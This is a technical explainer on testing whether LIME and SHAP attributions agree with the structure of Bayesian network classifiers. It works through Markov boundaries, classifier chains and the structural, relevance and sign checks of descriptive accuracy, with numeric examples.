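# Checking feature attributions against the known structure of a Bayesian network classifier

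## Bayesian network classifiers, feature attributions and reasons

A Bayesian network classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into classes, such as ill and healthy patients, and includes a graph of which variables depend on which others. A feature attribution is a number that a separate method assigns to each input, or feature, of a classifier for its contribution to one prediction. LIME and SHAP are two popular attribution methods. Users mostly see the output as a bar chart, with bars pointing one way for features that supported the prediction and the other way for features that counted against it.

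People usually turn to feature attribution charts because they cannot follow the model itself. Anyone who has a Bayesian network classifier also has its graph, so they can check whether the two agree when, for example, a SHAP chart shows that a feature supported a prediction. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) turns this check into formal tests, which LIME and SHAP often fail.

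An attribution chart can still be useful when the network's graph is available. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remark that specialists may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, while lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, hold that a simple model is its own best explanation and that only complex models need a simpler one to explain them. By that standard, presumably a network with five nodes is simple enough to be its own explanation and one with several dozen is not.

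### How a Bayesian network classifies

A Bayesian network has a node for each variable and arrows, or arcs, between some of the nodes, laid out so that nobody who follows the arrows can get back to the starting point. The node at the tail of an arc is a parent of the node at its head. Each variable also has a table of conditional probabilities, which lists how likely each of its values is for every combination of values that its parents can take. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete case. For features x₁ to xₙ and a class c, the product is

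P(x₁, …, xₙ, c) = P(c | parents of c) × P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The classifier fills in a case's observed features, computes this product for every class value, and picks the value with the largest product. That value is also the most probable one given the features, because each value's probability is its product divided by the same number, the probability of the features.

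Absent arcs matter as much as present ones, because each absent arc represents an independence assumption and reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. With 20 binary features and a binary class, there are more than two million possible combinations of values. A network whose only arcs run from the class to the features needs 41 probabilities to define a distribution over all of them.

None of this requires arcs to run from cause to effect. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), a paper on computing one family of attributions, points out that arcs encode conditional independencies and represent causes only if the network happens to reflect the causal structure. In the most common classifiers, the arcs run from the class to the features, for example from a disease to its symptoms, and inference runs in the opposite direction.

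*Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Bielza and Larrañaga, 2014) orders these models by how much structure they allow. The simplest is naive Bayes, in which the class is the only parent of every feature, so the model treats the features as independent within each class. The R package *bnclassify* includes an example that fits naive Bayes to a synthetic data set of cars with six features and four ratings. Among cars rated "good", the fitted probability of a low purchase price is 0.67 and the probability of a very high price is about 0.0001. Among cars rated unacceptable, these probabilities are 0.21 and 0.30. A very high price therefore makes a "good" rating very unlikely, whatever the other five features are.

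With two classes, c and c′, taking logarithms turns the naive Bayes product into a sum:

log P(c | x)/P(c′ | x) = log P(c)/P(c′) + Σ log P(xᵢ | c)/P(xᵢ | c′).

Each feature has its own term, which is positive if the feature's value is more common in class c than in class c′. These terms are close to a feature attribution, so naive Bayes will be a relatively easy case for the attribution methods.

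Features often depend on each other within a class. A tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier allows for some of this dependence by letting each feature have one other feature as a parent, in addition to the class. *Differentiable TAN Structure Learning for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which measures how much information each pair of features shares given the class, then keeps the tree of links with the largest total. On the car data, *bnclassify* adds three arcs between features: from purchase price to maintenance cost, from number of seats to safety, and from safety to boot size. These form a forest rather than a single tree, because the score used in that run leaves out arcs that improve the fit too little. Accuracy in cross-validation rises from 86% to 93%. A more general kind of classifier lets each feature have up to k other features as parents,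 with naive Bayes as the case k = 0 and the tree as k = 1.

An unrestricted Bayesian network classifier treats the class like any other variable, so the class may have parents, and some features may have no arc to or from it. Predicting the class requires only its Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes the class independent of all the others.

The classifiers discussed so far predict a single class. A classifier chain predicts several by putting classifiers in sequence, so that a class predicted by one is an input to a later one. The classifiers in the chain can be Bayesian networks or other models. Albini and colleagues also chain decision-tree classifiers, which they treat as black boxes, using only the connections between classifiers.

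### LIME, SHAP and the sign of a score

LIME needs nothing from a model except its outputs. To explain the prediction for an input x, it makes many altered copies of x by switching off a random selection of its features, runs the classifier on each copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to x. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets how local the explanation is. The method then fits a linear model g, choosing the coefficients that make

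Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as possible, where f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy z, and z′ records which features are still switched on in it. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short. The coefficients are the scores. In the paper's illustration a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model bends sharply even close to x, no linear fit may be faithful to it.

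SHAP rests on a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when one knows only the values of the features in the set S. The score of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ k! (n − k − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and k is the number of features in S. The factorials have a simple meaning. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how far the expected prediction moves when feature i comes up. The score is the average of those movements.

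The base value is the expected prediction when no feature is known. The scores always add up to the actual prediction minus the base value, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley rule satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's effect stays the same or grows. LIME also produces a sum of scores, but its usual weights violate local accuracy, the last condition or both.

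The formula does not specify how to fill in unknown features. Marginal SHAP fills them in without regard to the known features, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known features. The two methods agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the hidden choices in such methods.

For naive Bayes, Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, use the marginal version on the logarithmic scale and find that each feature's Shapley value is exactly its own term in the sum above minus the average of that term over the training data. (Their model also allows a weight on each feature.) SHAP scores here are therefore the model's own contributions, each shifted by a constant, and the shift can change their sign. A symptom that favours the diagnosis, but less than that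 feature does on average, has a positive term in the model and a negative SHAP score.

Albini and colleagues keep only the sign of each score and use it to define a reason, an ordered pair (V, W) meaning that the value of V helped to determine the value of W. A feature with a positive score for class C becomes a positive reason, which favours the predicted value of C, while one with a negative score becomes a negative reason, which opposes that value. Features with a score of zero are dropped. Discarding the sizes loses information, but it puts LIME and SHAP into a common form and turns each bar of the chart into a claim about two named variables that can be checked against a graph. In a chain, one class can also be a reason for another.

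### Descriptive accuracy

Checking whether explanations agree with each other would be a poor substitute for checking them against the model. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment with six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Explanations need to be judged by a standard outside the methods, and Albini and colleagues adopt one from *Interpretable machine learning* by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019).

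Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The model may approximate the data poorly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or the interpretation may misrepresent what the model has learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. They define descriptive accuracy as the degree to which a method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models".

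In one of their examples, a model fitted to 14,199 pneumonia patients had learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death, because the asthmatic patients in the data had received aggressive care. Listing asthma as a reason for this model's low-risk prediction describes the model correctly, but giving asthmatic patients lower priority on that basis would be a dangerous mistake caused by the model.

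Descriptive accuracy differs from fidelity, which LIME aims for. An explanation has fidelity if it reproduces the model's outputs, either everywhere or, for LIME, near one input. One can measure this by comparing the explanation's outputs with the model's on the same inputs. Albini and colleagues take descriptive accuracy to concern the model's inner workings as well, so two models with identical outputs could need different explanations.

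The 2019 wording does not quite require that reading, since "relationships learned" might mean only relationships between inputs and outputs. A recent restatement, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026), somewhat supports it by requiring an interpretation to reflect the system's internal decision-making logic. Bin Yu also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Neither text provides a test of whether a given explanation meets the requirement.

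### A chain with four features

Albini and colleagues illustrate their tests with a toy example from finance, in which every variable is either + or −. The features are the trend of a company's share price (s), a devaluation of the currency (d), a healthy housing market (h) and a negative news cycle (n). The classes are a drop in consumer confidence (c) and a problematic external event (e). The first classifier predicts c from d, h and n.

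| d | h | n | P(c = +) | Predicted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 0.60 | + |
| + | + | − | 0.35 | − |
| + | − | + | 1 | + |
| + | − | − | 0.60 | + |
| − | + | + | 0.60 | + |
| − | + | − | 0 | − |
| − | − | + | 1 | + |
| − | − | − | 0.35 | − |

A second classifier predicts e from s and c.

| s | c | P(e = +) | Predicted e |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.60 | + |
| + | − | 0 | − |
| − | + | 1 | + |
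| − | − | 0.35 | − |

In the input to explain, all four features are +. The first classifier gives c = + a probability of 0.60, so it predicts +. The second receives s = + and c = +, gives e = + a probability of 0.60, and also predicts +.

The first classifier passes only the predicted value of c to the second, not its probability. If the chain instead averaged over both values of c, the probability of e = + would be 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.36, and the prediction would change to −. Because only the value is passed, a feature can also change the probability of c considerably without changing the prediction for e. Changing h alone from + to − raises P(c = +) from 0.60 to 1, but the predicted value of c is + either way, so the second classifier receives the same input.

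Albini and colleagues also print the whole chain as a single table, which lists the predicted values of c and e, with their probabilities, for each of the sixteen combinations of s, d, h and n. The table's outputs match the chain's in every row, so the two score the same on any measure of fidelity. However, the table omits the chain's intermediate step, in which d, h and n affect e only through c.

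For the prediction e = +, Albini and colleagues report SHAP scores of −0.20 for s, 0.03 for d, −0.05 for h and 0.25 for n. The Shapley formula gives these scores if all sixteen inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP coincide. The base value, which is the expected probability of e = + before any feature is revealed, is 0.57. Revealing n = + first raises this probability to 0.80, a gain of 0.23. Revealing it last, when the other three are already known to be +, raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.60, a gain of 0.30. The average gain over all orders is 0.25, which is the score of n. The four scores sum to 0.03, the difference between the base value and the actual probability of 0.60.

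Keeping only the signs in the SHAP explanation leaves two positive reasons, (d, e) and (n, e), and two negative ones, (s, e) and (h, e). The chain's graph has arcs from d, h and n to c, and from s and c to e. Only one of the four pairs, (s, e), is an arc in this graph.

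## Which links the classifier uses

In the finance chain, an arc from d to c means that a classifier uses d to predict c, so reasons and arcs point the same way. In naive Bayes they point in opposite directions, so a reason such as (purchase price, rating) matches no arc of the car network, although the price helps determine the predicted rating. A test that compared reasons with arcs would reject every explanation of a naive Bayes prediction.

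Albini and colleagues compare explanations with the classifier's structural description, which is the set of ordered pairs (V, W) in which the classifier uses V directly to evaluate W. Together, the variables paired with W must completely determine the classifier's evaluation of W. Albini and colleagues call these variables the parents of W, but they need not be W's parents in the network, so "inputs" is less misleading. Each case comes with its feature values given, so the classifier evaluates only the classes, and the second variable in every pair is a class.

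### Reversing the arcs

One way to get such pairs is to turn the arcs around. Albini, Rago and colleagues, in *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020), draw what they call influences from the set

{(x, c) : c is a class and the network has an arc from c to x}.

*Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) includes the example of a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions, with arcs from the decision to four features: work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grades. Reversing the arcs gives four influences, one from each feature to the decision. The definition lets the modeller keep only some of the reversed arcs, depending on the classifier, but Rago, Albini and colleagues keep all four.

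The rule ignores arcs between features. This is harmless because no feature needs evaluating, but the rule fails when the class has a parent. For example, if infection is the class and the network has an arc from exposure to infection, exposure helps to predict infection, but the rule produces no pair for it. Both 2020 papers mention possible problems with more complex networks. Rago and colleagues note that inference may sometimes follow the arcs, or connect variables that have no arc between them, and leave those cases to future work. The 2023 paper uses the Markov boundary to handle them.

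### d-separation and the Markov boundary

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, ask when one can tell from the graph alone that learning one variable's value does not change the probability of another. The answer depends on which variables are already known.

Take two variables and a set L of known variables. A trail is any sequence of arcs that connects the two variables, whichever way the arcs point. L blocks a trail if the trail passes through a node of either of these kinds:

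- a node in L at which the trail's two arrowheads do not meet;
- a node at which the two arrowheads do meet, provided that neither this node nor any of its descendants is in L.

If L blocks every trail between the two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given L in every distribution that fits the graph. Geiger and colleagues also cite the converse result that if L leaves some trail open, the two variables are dependent given L in at least one distribution that fits the graph. No purely graphical test could therefore find more independences than d-separation does.

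A small invented network shows both kinds of blocking. Its arcs run from crowded housing to exposure, from exposure to infection, from infection to fever, and from fever to absence from work. Another arc runs from recent vaccination to fever, because vaccines can cause fever. The class is infection.

Once exposure is known, crowded housing provides no further information about infection, because the only trail between them runs through exposure. Absence from work likewise provides none once fever is known. Vaccination and infection both have arrows into fever, so vaccination is irrelevant to infection while fever and absence are both unknown. Learning that the patient has a fever opens the trail between them, so vaccination can then help predict infection.

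Suppose that an exposed patient has a 10% chance of infection and that infection causes fever 90% of the time. Among the uninfected, 10% of the unvaccinated and 50% of the recently vaccinated have a fever. For an unvaccinated patient, the probability of infection with fever is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the probability of fever without infection is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so a feverish patient has a 0.50 probability of infection. For a recently vaccinated patient, the probability of fever without infection rises to 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, and the probability of infection given fever falls to 0.17, because the vaccine could also explain the fever.

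The Markov boundary of infection in this network consists of exposure, fever and vaccination. Given these three, infection is independent of every other variable, and no smaller set has this property. In general, the boundary read off a graph consists of a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, called co-parents.

The product formula for a Bayesian network leads to the same list. When all the features are known, the classifier compares the product for one class value with the product for another. Any factor that does not contain the class is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

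P(c | x) ∝ P(c | parents of c) × Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ),

where the product Π runs only over the children of c. The variables that appear in what remains are the parents of c, its children, and the other parents of those children. A program that computed the class probability from this shorter formula would never have to look up anything else, which is why the boundary can serve as the class's list of inputs.

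Every variable on the list is also needed, at least for an accurate probability. Strobl and Visweswaran (2015), in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models*, prove that a set of variables is a Markov boundary exactly when it is a smallest set that predicts as well as possible. They assume a learner that can approximate any conditional distribution and a performance measure that is highest only when the learner estimates that distribution accurately. If only the predicted label mattered, a shorter list might be enough, since a feature can shift the probability of a class without ever changing which class is most probable. The checks that Albini and colleagues propose for a reason's relevance and sign concern probabilities, so the full boundary suits those checks better.

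This argument assumes that no feature values are missing. If the value for fever is missing from a patient's record, absence from work becomes evidence of infection, because fever blocks the trail between them only when its value is known. A fixed list of inputs is therefore correct only for a classifier that always receives all of its features.

### Reading the boundary from the graph or from the numbers

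The boundary has two definitions, one based on the graph and one based on the probability distribution. *Recursive Causal Discovery* (2024) gives both and notes that they agree if the distribution is faithful to the graph, meaning that it has no independences beyond those implied by d-separation. Without faithfulness, the parents, children and co-parents still suffice to predict the class, but some of them may be redundant.

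If a feature in a naive Bayes classifier has the same probabilities in every class, its value never changes the prediction. The graphical boundary still includes the feature because the graph has an arc to it, but the boundary in the distribution, which is defined by conditional independence, leaves it out. Albini and colleagues use this second definition, yet they say that the structural description of naive Bayes contains every pair of a feature and a class. Strictly, that is true only of the graphical boundary. The difference will seldom matter in practice, since probabilities estimated from data are rarely exactly equal.

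A distribution can also have more than one boundary. If one variable is an exact copy of another, each makes the other redundant, and the distribution doesn't determine which of them belongs on the list. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* studies this problem in gene data, where several different sets of genes may predict a trait equally well. According to *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021), the problem can't arise for binary variables if every combination of values has a probability above zero.

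Bayesian network classifiers often meet this condition because a common estimation method, which Bielza and Larrañaga describe, adds a small constant to every count before dividing, so a combination absent from the data still gets a positive probability. The condition applies to the model's own distribution. Even if two columns of the data are identical, naive Bayes treats them as separate evidence and multiplies in a factor for each, so both belong in its description.

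### Three kinds of network

In naive Bayes, the class has no parents, every feature is its child, and no feature has another parent, so the boundary is the set of all features. For the car data, the structural description contains six pairs, one from each feature to the rating. These are the network's six arcs reversed.

A tree-augmented network has additional arcs between features, such as the one from purchase price to maintenance cost in the car data. This arc makes purchase price a co-parent of the rating as well as its child, but purchase price was already in the boundary, so the description still consists of the same six pairs. *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997) introduced this kind of network and made the class a parent of every feature so that the class probability would take every feature into account.

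The two car classifiers thus have the same structural description, although they combine the features differently. The description lists which variables the classifier uses for the rating, but not how they interact. For example, it omits that in the tree-augmented model, the effect of maintenance cost on the rating depends on the purchase price.

In an unrestricted network, some features can drop out. For the infection example, the description is

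{(exposure, infection), (fever, infection), (vaccination, infection)}.

Crowded housing and absence from work are features in the data set, but they are not inputs of the class, infection. Reversing the network's arcs would have given only the link from fever to infection. Exposure is also an input because it is a parent of infection, and its link follows the direction of the arc. Vaccination has no arc to or from infection, but it is an input because it is a co-parent, meaning that the two share a child. This does not settle whether a co-parent is a satisfactory reason for a classification.

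The learning procedure partly determines how many features drop out. Friedman and colleagues point out that the usual scores for learning an unrestricted network measure how well it models all the variables together. One part of the score measures how well the network predicts the class from the features, and the other how well it predicts the features themselves. With many features the second part dominates, so a network can score well while predicting the class poorly. On 25 data sets, unrestricted networks did significantly better than naive Bayes on some and worse on others.

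Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, has an option that alters the learned network until every node is in the class's Markov boundary. The structural description then contains every feature, whereas without the option it may contain only a few. Two people who train on the same data with different settings can therefore get different lists of acceptable reasons, each correct for its own classifier.

### Arcs that can point either way

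Some arcs can be reversed without changing any independence. In the car network, you can reverse the arc from rating to purchase price and recompute the two tables, because P(rating) × P(price | rating) equals P(price) × P(rating | price). The new network represents the same distribution and makes the same predictions. Reversing a second arc as well would make two arrows meet at the rating, which changes the independences.

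Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and data alone cannot distinguish them. The boundary is the same in all of them because it depends only on independences. The reversed-arc rule is less stable, since after the change it no longer produces the pair (purchase price, rating), even though the classifier's predictions are the same. This is a good reason to prefer the boundary, particularly for a network learned from data, where the direction of an arc may be arbitrary.

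### Several classes in a chain

With more than one class, the boundary alone is not enough to decide which links the classifier uses. A node's boundary contains its parents, its children and its children's other parents, so if A is in B's boundary, B is also in A's. Two neighbouring classes in a single network would therefore each be an input to the other, and neither could be evaluated first.

A classifier chain avoids the circle by fixing an order. In the finance example, the classifier for c receives d, h and n, which gives the pairs (d, c), (h, c) and (n, c). The classifier for e receives s and the predicted value of c, which gives (s, e) and (c, e). The structural description of the chain is the union,

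{(d, c), (h, c), (n, c), (s, e), (c, e)}.

One can derive the description by knowing only what each classifier receives, without knowing how either works internally. This makes the method widely applicable, but the description can include features that a classifier doesn't use. For example, a decision tree may receive ten features and split on only four. If one treats the tree as a black box, all ten count as inputs, and an explanation that names one of the six unused features would still agree with the description. If the classifiers in the chain are Bayesian networks, one can get a more precise description by taking each class's boundary within its own network.

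The description also applies to every case at once. It includes the pair (d, c) because d affects the probability of c in some cases. For example, when h = + and n = −, changing d from + to − lowers the probability of c = + from 0.35 to 0. In the case to explain, where all the features are +, the same change leaves the probability at 0.60.

The equivalent sixteen-row table skips the step through c, so its description would include (d, e). It is debatable whether such a difference should count.

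### Playing outside

Rago and colleagues use a chain in which the order of computation does not match the underlying graph. The features are wind (w), temperature (t) and pressure (p), and the classes are raining (r) and play outside (o). The graph has five arcs: from o to w, t and r, and from r to t and p. Wind and temperature can be low, medium or high, and pressure can be low or high, so there are 18 possible inputs.

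The chain first predicts r with a naive Bayes classifier that uses only t and p. For medium temperature and low pressure, the product for rain is 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.126, and the product for no rain is 0.33 × 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.003. The probability of rain is roughly 0.97, so the chain predicts rain. A second naive Bayes classifier then predicts o from w, t and the predicted value of r. If the wind is low, the product against playing outside is 0.78 × 0.28 × 0.22 × 0.85, or about 0.041, and the product for playing outside is about 0.002, so the chain predicts staying in.

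The structural description follows from these two steps:

{(t, r), (p, r), (w, o), (t, o), (r, o)}.

The links this classifier uses are the network's five arcs, reversed. An attribution method that explains both classes pairs each feature with each class, which gives six pairs, including (w, r). Rago and colleagues object to this pair, arguing that wind cannot influence raining in their classifier.

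They are right about the chain, which computes r from temperature and pressure alone, so changing the wind cannot alter its prediction of rain or the probability it assigns to it. But the graph by itself does not justify the claim. Wind and raining are both children of o, whose value is unknown when the chain predicts r, so the trail from w through o to r is open. Full probabilistic inference in the same network could therefore use the wind when computing the probability of rain.

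If we fit the network's tables to the 18 inputs and their classes, using the same smoothing as Rago and colleagues, the probability of rain given only the wind is about 0.58 for low wind and 0.71 for high wind. The probability is lower for low wind because low wind makes playing outside more likely, and playing outside almost rules out rain.

Among the 18 cases, rain occurs in four of the six at each wind strength. The full network's link between wind and rain comes from its assumption that the two are independent once o is known, which these data do not support. Predicting rain without wind, as the chain does, happens to fit the data better.

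A structural description therefore records a computation, and the variables relevant to each other in that computation can differ from those in the joint distribution that the graph represents. In the graph, the boundary of r is {o, t, p} and the boundary of o is {w, t, r}, so each class is in the other's boundary. The chain keeps (r, o) and drops (o, r) because it predicts r first. A designer could start from the same graph and predict o first, from wind and temperature, and then r from temperature, pressure and the predicted value of o. The description would then contain (o, r) instead of (r, o), and wind could change the prediction for r by changing the prediction for o.

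## The test for structural consistency

With the structural description in hand, one can test an explanation by comparing two sets of pairs. An explanation of a prediction consists of a set R₊ of positive reasons and a set R₋ of negative reasons, with no pair in both. If SD is the classifier's structural description, the explanation passes the structural check if and only if

R₊ ∪ R₋ ⊆ SD.

Every reason must be a link that the classifier uses. Albini and colleagues call this property structural descriptive accuracy. It does not depend on the signs of the reasons, so relabelling a positive reason as negative never changes the result. An explanation fails if even one pair is outside SD, although one can also report the share of pairs that fail.

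### From scores to pairs

Four steps turn the scores from LIME or SHAP into pairs and test them:

1. Choose a class C to explain and find the value that the classifier predicts for it.
2. Run the attribution method on the probability of that value, to get a score for each feature X.
3. Put the pair (X, C) into R₊ or R₋ according to the sign of the score, and drop features that score zero.
4. Look up each pair in SD. The explanation passes if all of them are there.

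The second step needs some care because software may return scores for every value of the class. With a binary class, SHAP's scores for the two values are the same numbers with opposite signs, since the two probabilities add up to 1.

Every pair this procedure produces runs from a feature to the class C, so a flat explanation can never contain a link between two classes, such as (c, e) in the finance chain. The only feature among the inputs of e is s, so a flat explanation of e passes only if it names s alone or no feature at all. In naive Bayes, every feature is an input of the class, so a flat explanation passes whatever the scores are, and a pass is no evidence that the attribution method works well.

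### Changing one variable at a time

The structural description covers all cases at once, whereas Albini and colleagues' other two checks concern the case at hand. Both compare the classifier's probability before and after a change to one variable. The notation for the probability after the change is

P(W = w | x, set(V = v′)),

where x is the input, w is the predicted value of W, and v′ is some value of V other than its actual value v. For a class, the "actual" value is the predicted one. The meaning of "set" depends on what V is:

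- If V is a feature, replace its value in x with v′, leave the other features as they are, and run the classifier again. In a chain, any later classifier receives whatever the earlier ones now predict.
- If V is a class, condition on V = v′. In a chain, the later classifier receives v′ instead of the value that the earlier one predicted.

In the finance example, set(n = −) lowers the probability of c = + from 0.60 to 0.35. The first classifier now predicts c = −, and the probability of e = + falls from 0.60 to 0. With set(c = −), the second classifier receives c = − directly, and the probability of e = + again falls to 0, although n is still +.

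An explanation passes the relevance check if, for every reason (V, W) in it, there is at least one value v′ ≠ v with

P(W = w | x) ≠ P(W = w | x, set(V = v′)).

It passes the sign check if, for every reason (V, W) in it and every value v′ ≠ v,

P(W = w | x) > P(W = w | x, set(V = v′)) when (V, W) is in R₊, and

P(W = w | x) < P(W = w | x, set(V = v′)) when (V, W) is in R₋.

The relevance check's published name is naive descriptive accuracy, and the sign check's is dialectical descriptive accuracy. Checking a reason whose first variable has k values takes at most k − 1 further predictions, while the structural check takes none.

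The word "dialectical" comes from argumentation theory. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of an argument, data support a claim, and a warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim. In a reason (V, W), the value of V is the data and the predicted value of W is the claim. Albini and colleagues look for the warrant in the classifier. If no change to V would affect the probability of the claim, the reason has no warrant. They take the division into R₊ and R₋ from bipolar argumentation frameworks, which are graphs of arguments in which each arrow represents either support or attack.

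The sign check resembles the condition on such graphs that support should strengthen an argument and attack should weaken it. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) proves a related property for debate-style explanations: a new attack always lowers an argument's strength, while a new support raises it or leaves it unchanged.

### SHAP's explanation of the external event

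The table lists each feature's SHAP score for the prediction e = + to three decimals, the probability of e = + after changing that feature alone from + to −, and the result of each check. The probability is 0.60 before any change.

| Reason | SHAP score | P(e = +) after the change | Structural | Relevance | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, e), negative | −0.195 | 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| (d, e), positive | 0.026 | 0.60 | fail | fail | fail |
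| (h, e), negative | −0.051 | 0.60 | fail | fail | fail |
| (n, e), positive | 0.255 | 0 | fail | pass | pass |

The explanation as a whole fails all three checks. Changing d or h alone does not alter the predicted value of c, so the probability of e = + stays at 0.60. (The running text of the 2023 paper gives this unchanged probability as 1, but its tables give 0.60.)

SHAP still gives d a positive score because it averages over cases in which h and n have other values, and d matters in some of those cases. For example, if h and n are both − and s is +, changing d from + to − lowers the probability of e = + from 0.60 to 0. The positive reason (d, e) would pass the relevance and sign checks for that prediction. It would still fail the structural check, because whether a pair is in the structural description doesn't depend on the case.

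The failure of (n, e) is easier to dispute. The news cycle has the largest score of the four features, and changing it alone reverses the prediction for e. The pair fails the structural check only because the news cycle affects e indirectly, through c.

For a reason from a feature to a class, the relevance and sign checks use only the classifier's outputs, so they give the same results for the chain as for the single sixteen-row table with the same outputs. The structural check gives different results. SHAP's explanation would pass it for the table, because the table's description links every feature directly to e, but (d, e) and (h, e) would still fail the other two checks.

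### How the checks relate

Any explanation that passes the sign check also passes the relevance check. For any reason (V, W) in such an explanation and any value v′ of V other than v, the sign check requires P(W = w | x) to be strictly greater than P(W = w | x, set(V = v′)) if the reason is positive, and strictly smaller if it is negative. The two probabilities differ in either case, which is all the relevance check requires.

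The proof assumes that V has at least two values. If V had only one, its value could not be changed, so the reason would pass the sign check by default and fail the relevance check.

A reason that passes the relevance check can still fail the sign check, as (s, e) does if one relabels it as a positive reason. When a variable has more than two values, a reason can even fail the sign check under both labels. In the "play outside" chain, the probability of rain is 0.975 at medium temperature and low pressure. Changing the temperature to low leaves the probability at 0.975, while changing it to high raises the probability to 0.999. Temperature is therefore relevant to the prediction of rain. But it is not a positive reason, because neither change lowers the probability, and it is not a negative reason, because the change to low does not raise it.

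The sign check is hard to pass for variables with many values, because the actual value must make the predicted class either more probable or less probable than every alternative value does. Suppose that W is binary, V has five values, and the other inputs stay fixed. At most two of the five values can pass: the one at which W = + is most probable and the one at which it is least probable. The three middle values fail even if the probability rises steadily from the lowest value of V to the highest.

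In 2020, Rago and colleagues used the same condition to select links for their own explanations and measured how often it holds. In a naive Bayes classifier for the car data, where every feature has more than two values, about 60% of the links from a feature to the rating had a valid sign on average. In a naive Bayes classifier for voting records, where every feature is binary, all the links from a feature to the class had a valid sign.

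They also propose a weaker condition, which compares the actual probability with an average over the alternative values, weighted by how common each value is. For temperature and rain, that average is 0.987. The actual probability of 0.975 is lower, so medium temperature becomes a negative reason. A binary variable has only one alternative value, so the two conditions are equivalent.

A reason can pass the relevance and sign checks but fail the structural check. The positive reason (n, e) does so because the pair is not in the structural description. A reason can also pass the structural check and fail the other two. The pair (d, c) is in the description, but d makes no difference to c when all features are +, so the reason fails the relevance and sign checks whatever its sign. Finally, a reason can fail only the sign check. Changing h to − makes c = + more probable, so (h, c) with a positive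 label passes the structural and relevance checks but has the wrong sign.

If a reason (V, W) passes the relevance check, the structural description must still contain a route from V to W, such as the one from n through c to e, because a change to V can affect W only along links in the description. When the classifier has only one class, any such route from a feature to the class is a single link, so a relevant feature is always an input of the class. A flat explanation that passes the relevance check therefore also passes the structural check.

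In the infection network, for example, a reason from crowded housing to infection fails both checks. A reason can pass the relevance check but fail the structural check only if the network has several classes and the influence runs through one of them.

### Joint changes and impossible cases

Changing one variable at a time can miss features that matter together. In the finance chain with h = − and the other three features at +, the first classifier gives c = + a probability of 1. Changing d, h or n alone doesn't alter its prediction, so the probability of e = + stays at 0.60, and a reason from any of the three to e fails the relevance check. Changing d and n together makes the classifier predict c = −, and the probability of e = + falls to 0.

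Another approach to explaining Bayesian network classifiers handles such cases by looking for combinations of feature values. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) defines a "sufficient reason" as a minimal set of the case's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The prediction e = + has two sufficient reasons here: n = + alone, and d = + together with h = −. Each guarantees the prediction without the other, so changing any single feature doesn't affect it.

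Pairs that follow the chain step by step recover part of this. Changing h or n alone lowers the probability of c = + from 1 to 0.60, so (h, c) and (n, c) pass all three checks as positive reasons. The pair (c, e) also passes all three as a positive reason. The pair (d, c) still fails the relevance check, even though d = + belongs to one of the sufficient reasons.

Changing one variable alone can also produce a case that could never occur. If a patient's record lists a pregnancy, set(sex = male) produces a pregnant man, but the classifier still returns a probability, which can determine whether a reason passes the relevance and sign checks. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) would rule this out, because one of its conditions for a faithful attribution is that two models that agree on every input the data can contain must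 receive identical attributions. Two classifiers that differ only on pregnant men agree on all such inputs, yet the sign check could accept a reason for one and reject it for the other. The structural check avoids this problem because it doesn't alter any cases.

### Omissions

An empty explanation passes all three checks because it contains no reason that could fail. Similarly, deleting reasons never turns a pass into a failure, and deleting enough of them always turns a failure into a pass. SHAP's explanation of e = + passes every check if we delete every reason except (s, e). The user then sees only one reason, which counts against the prediction.

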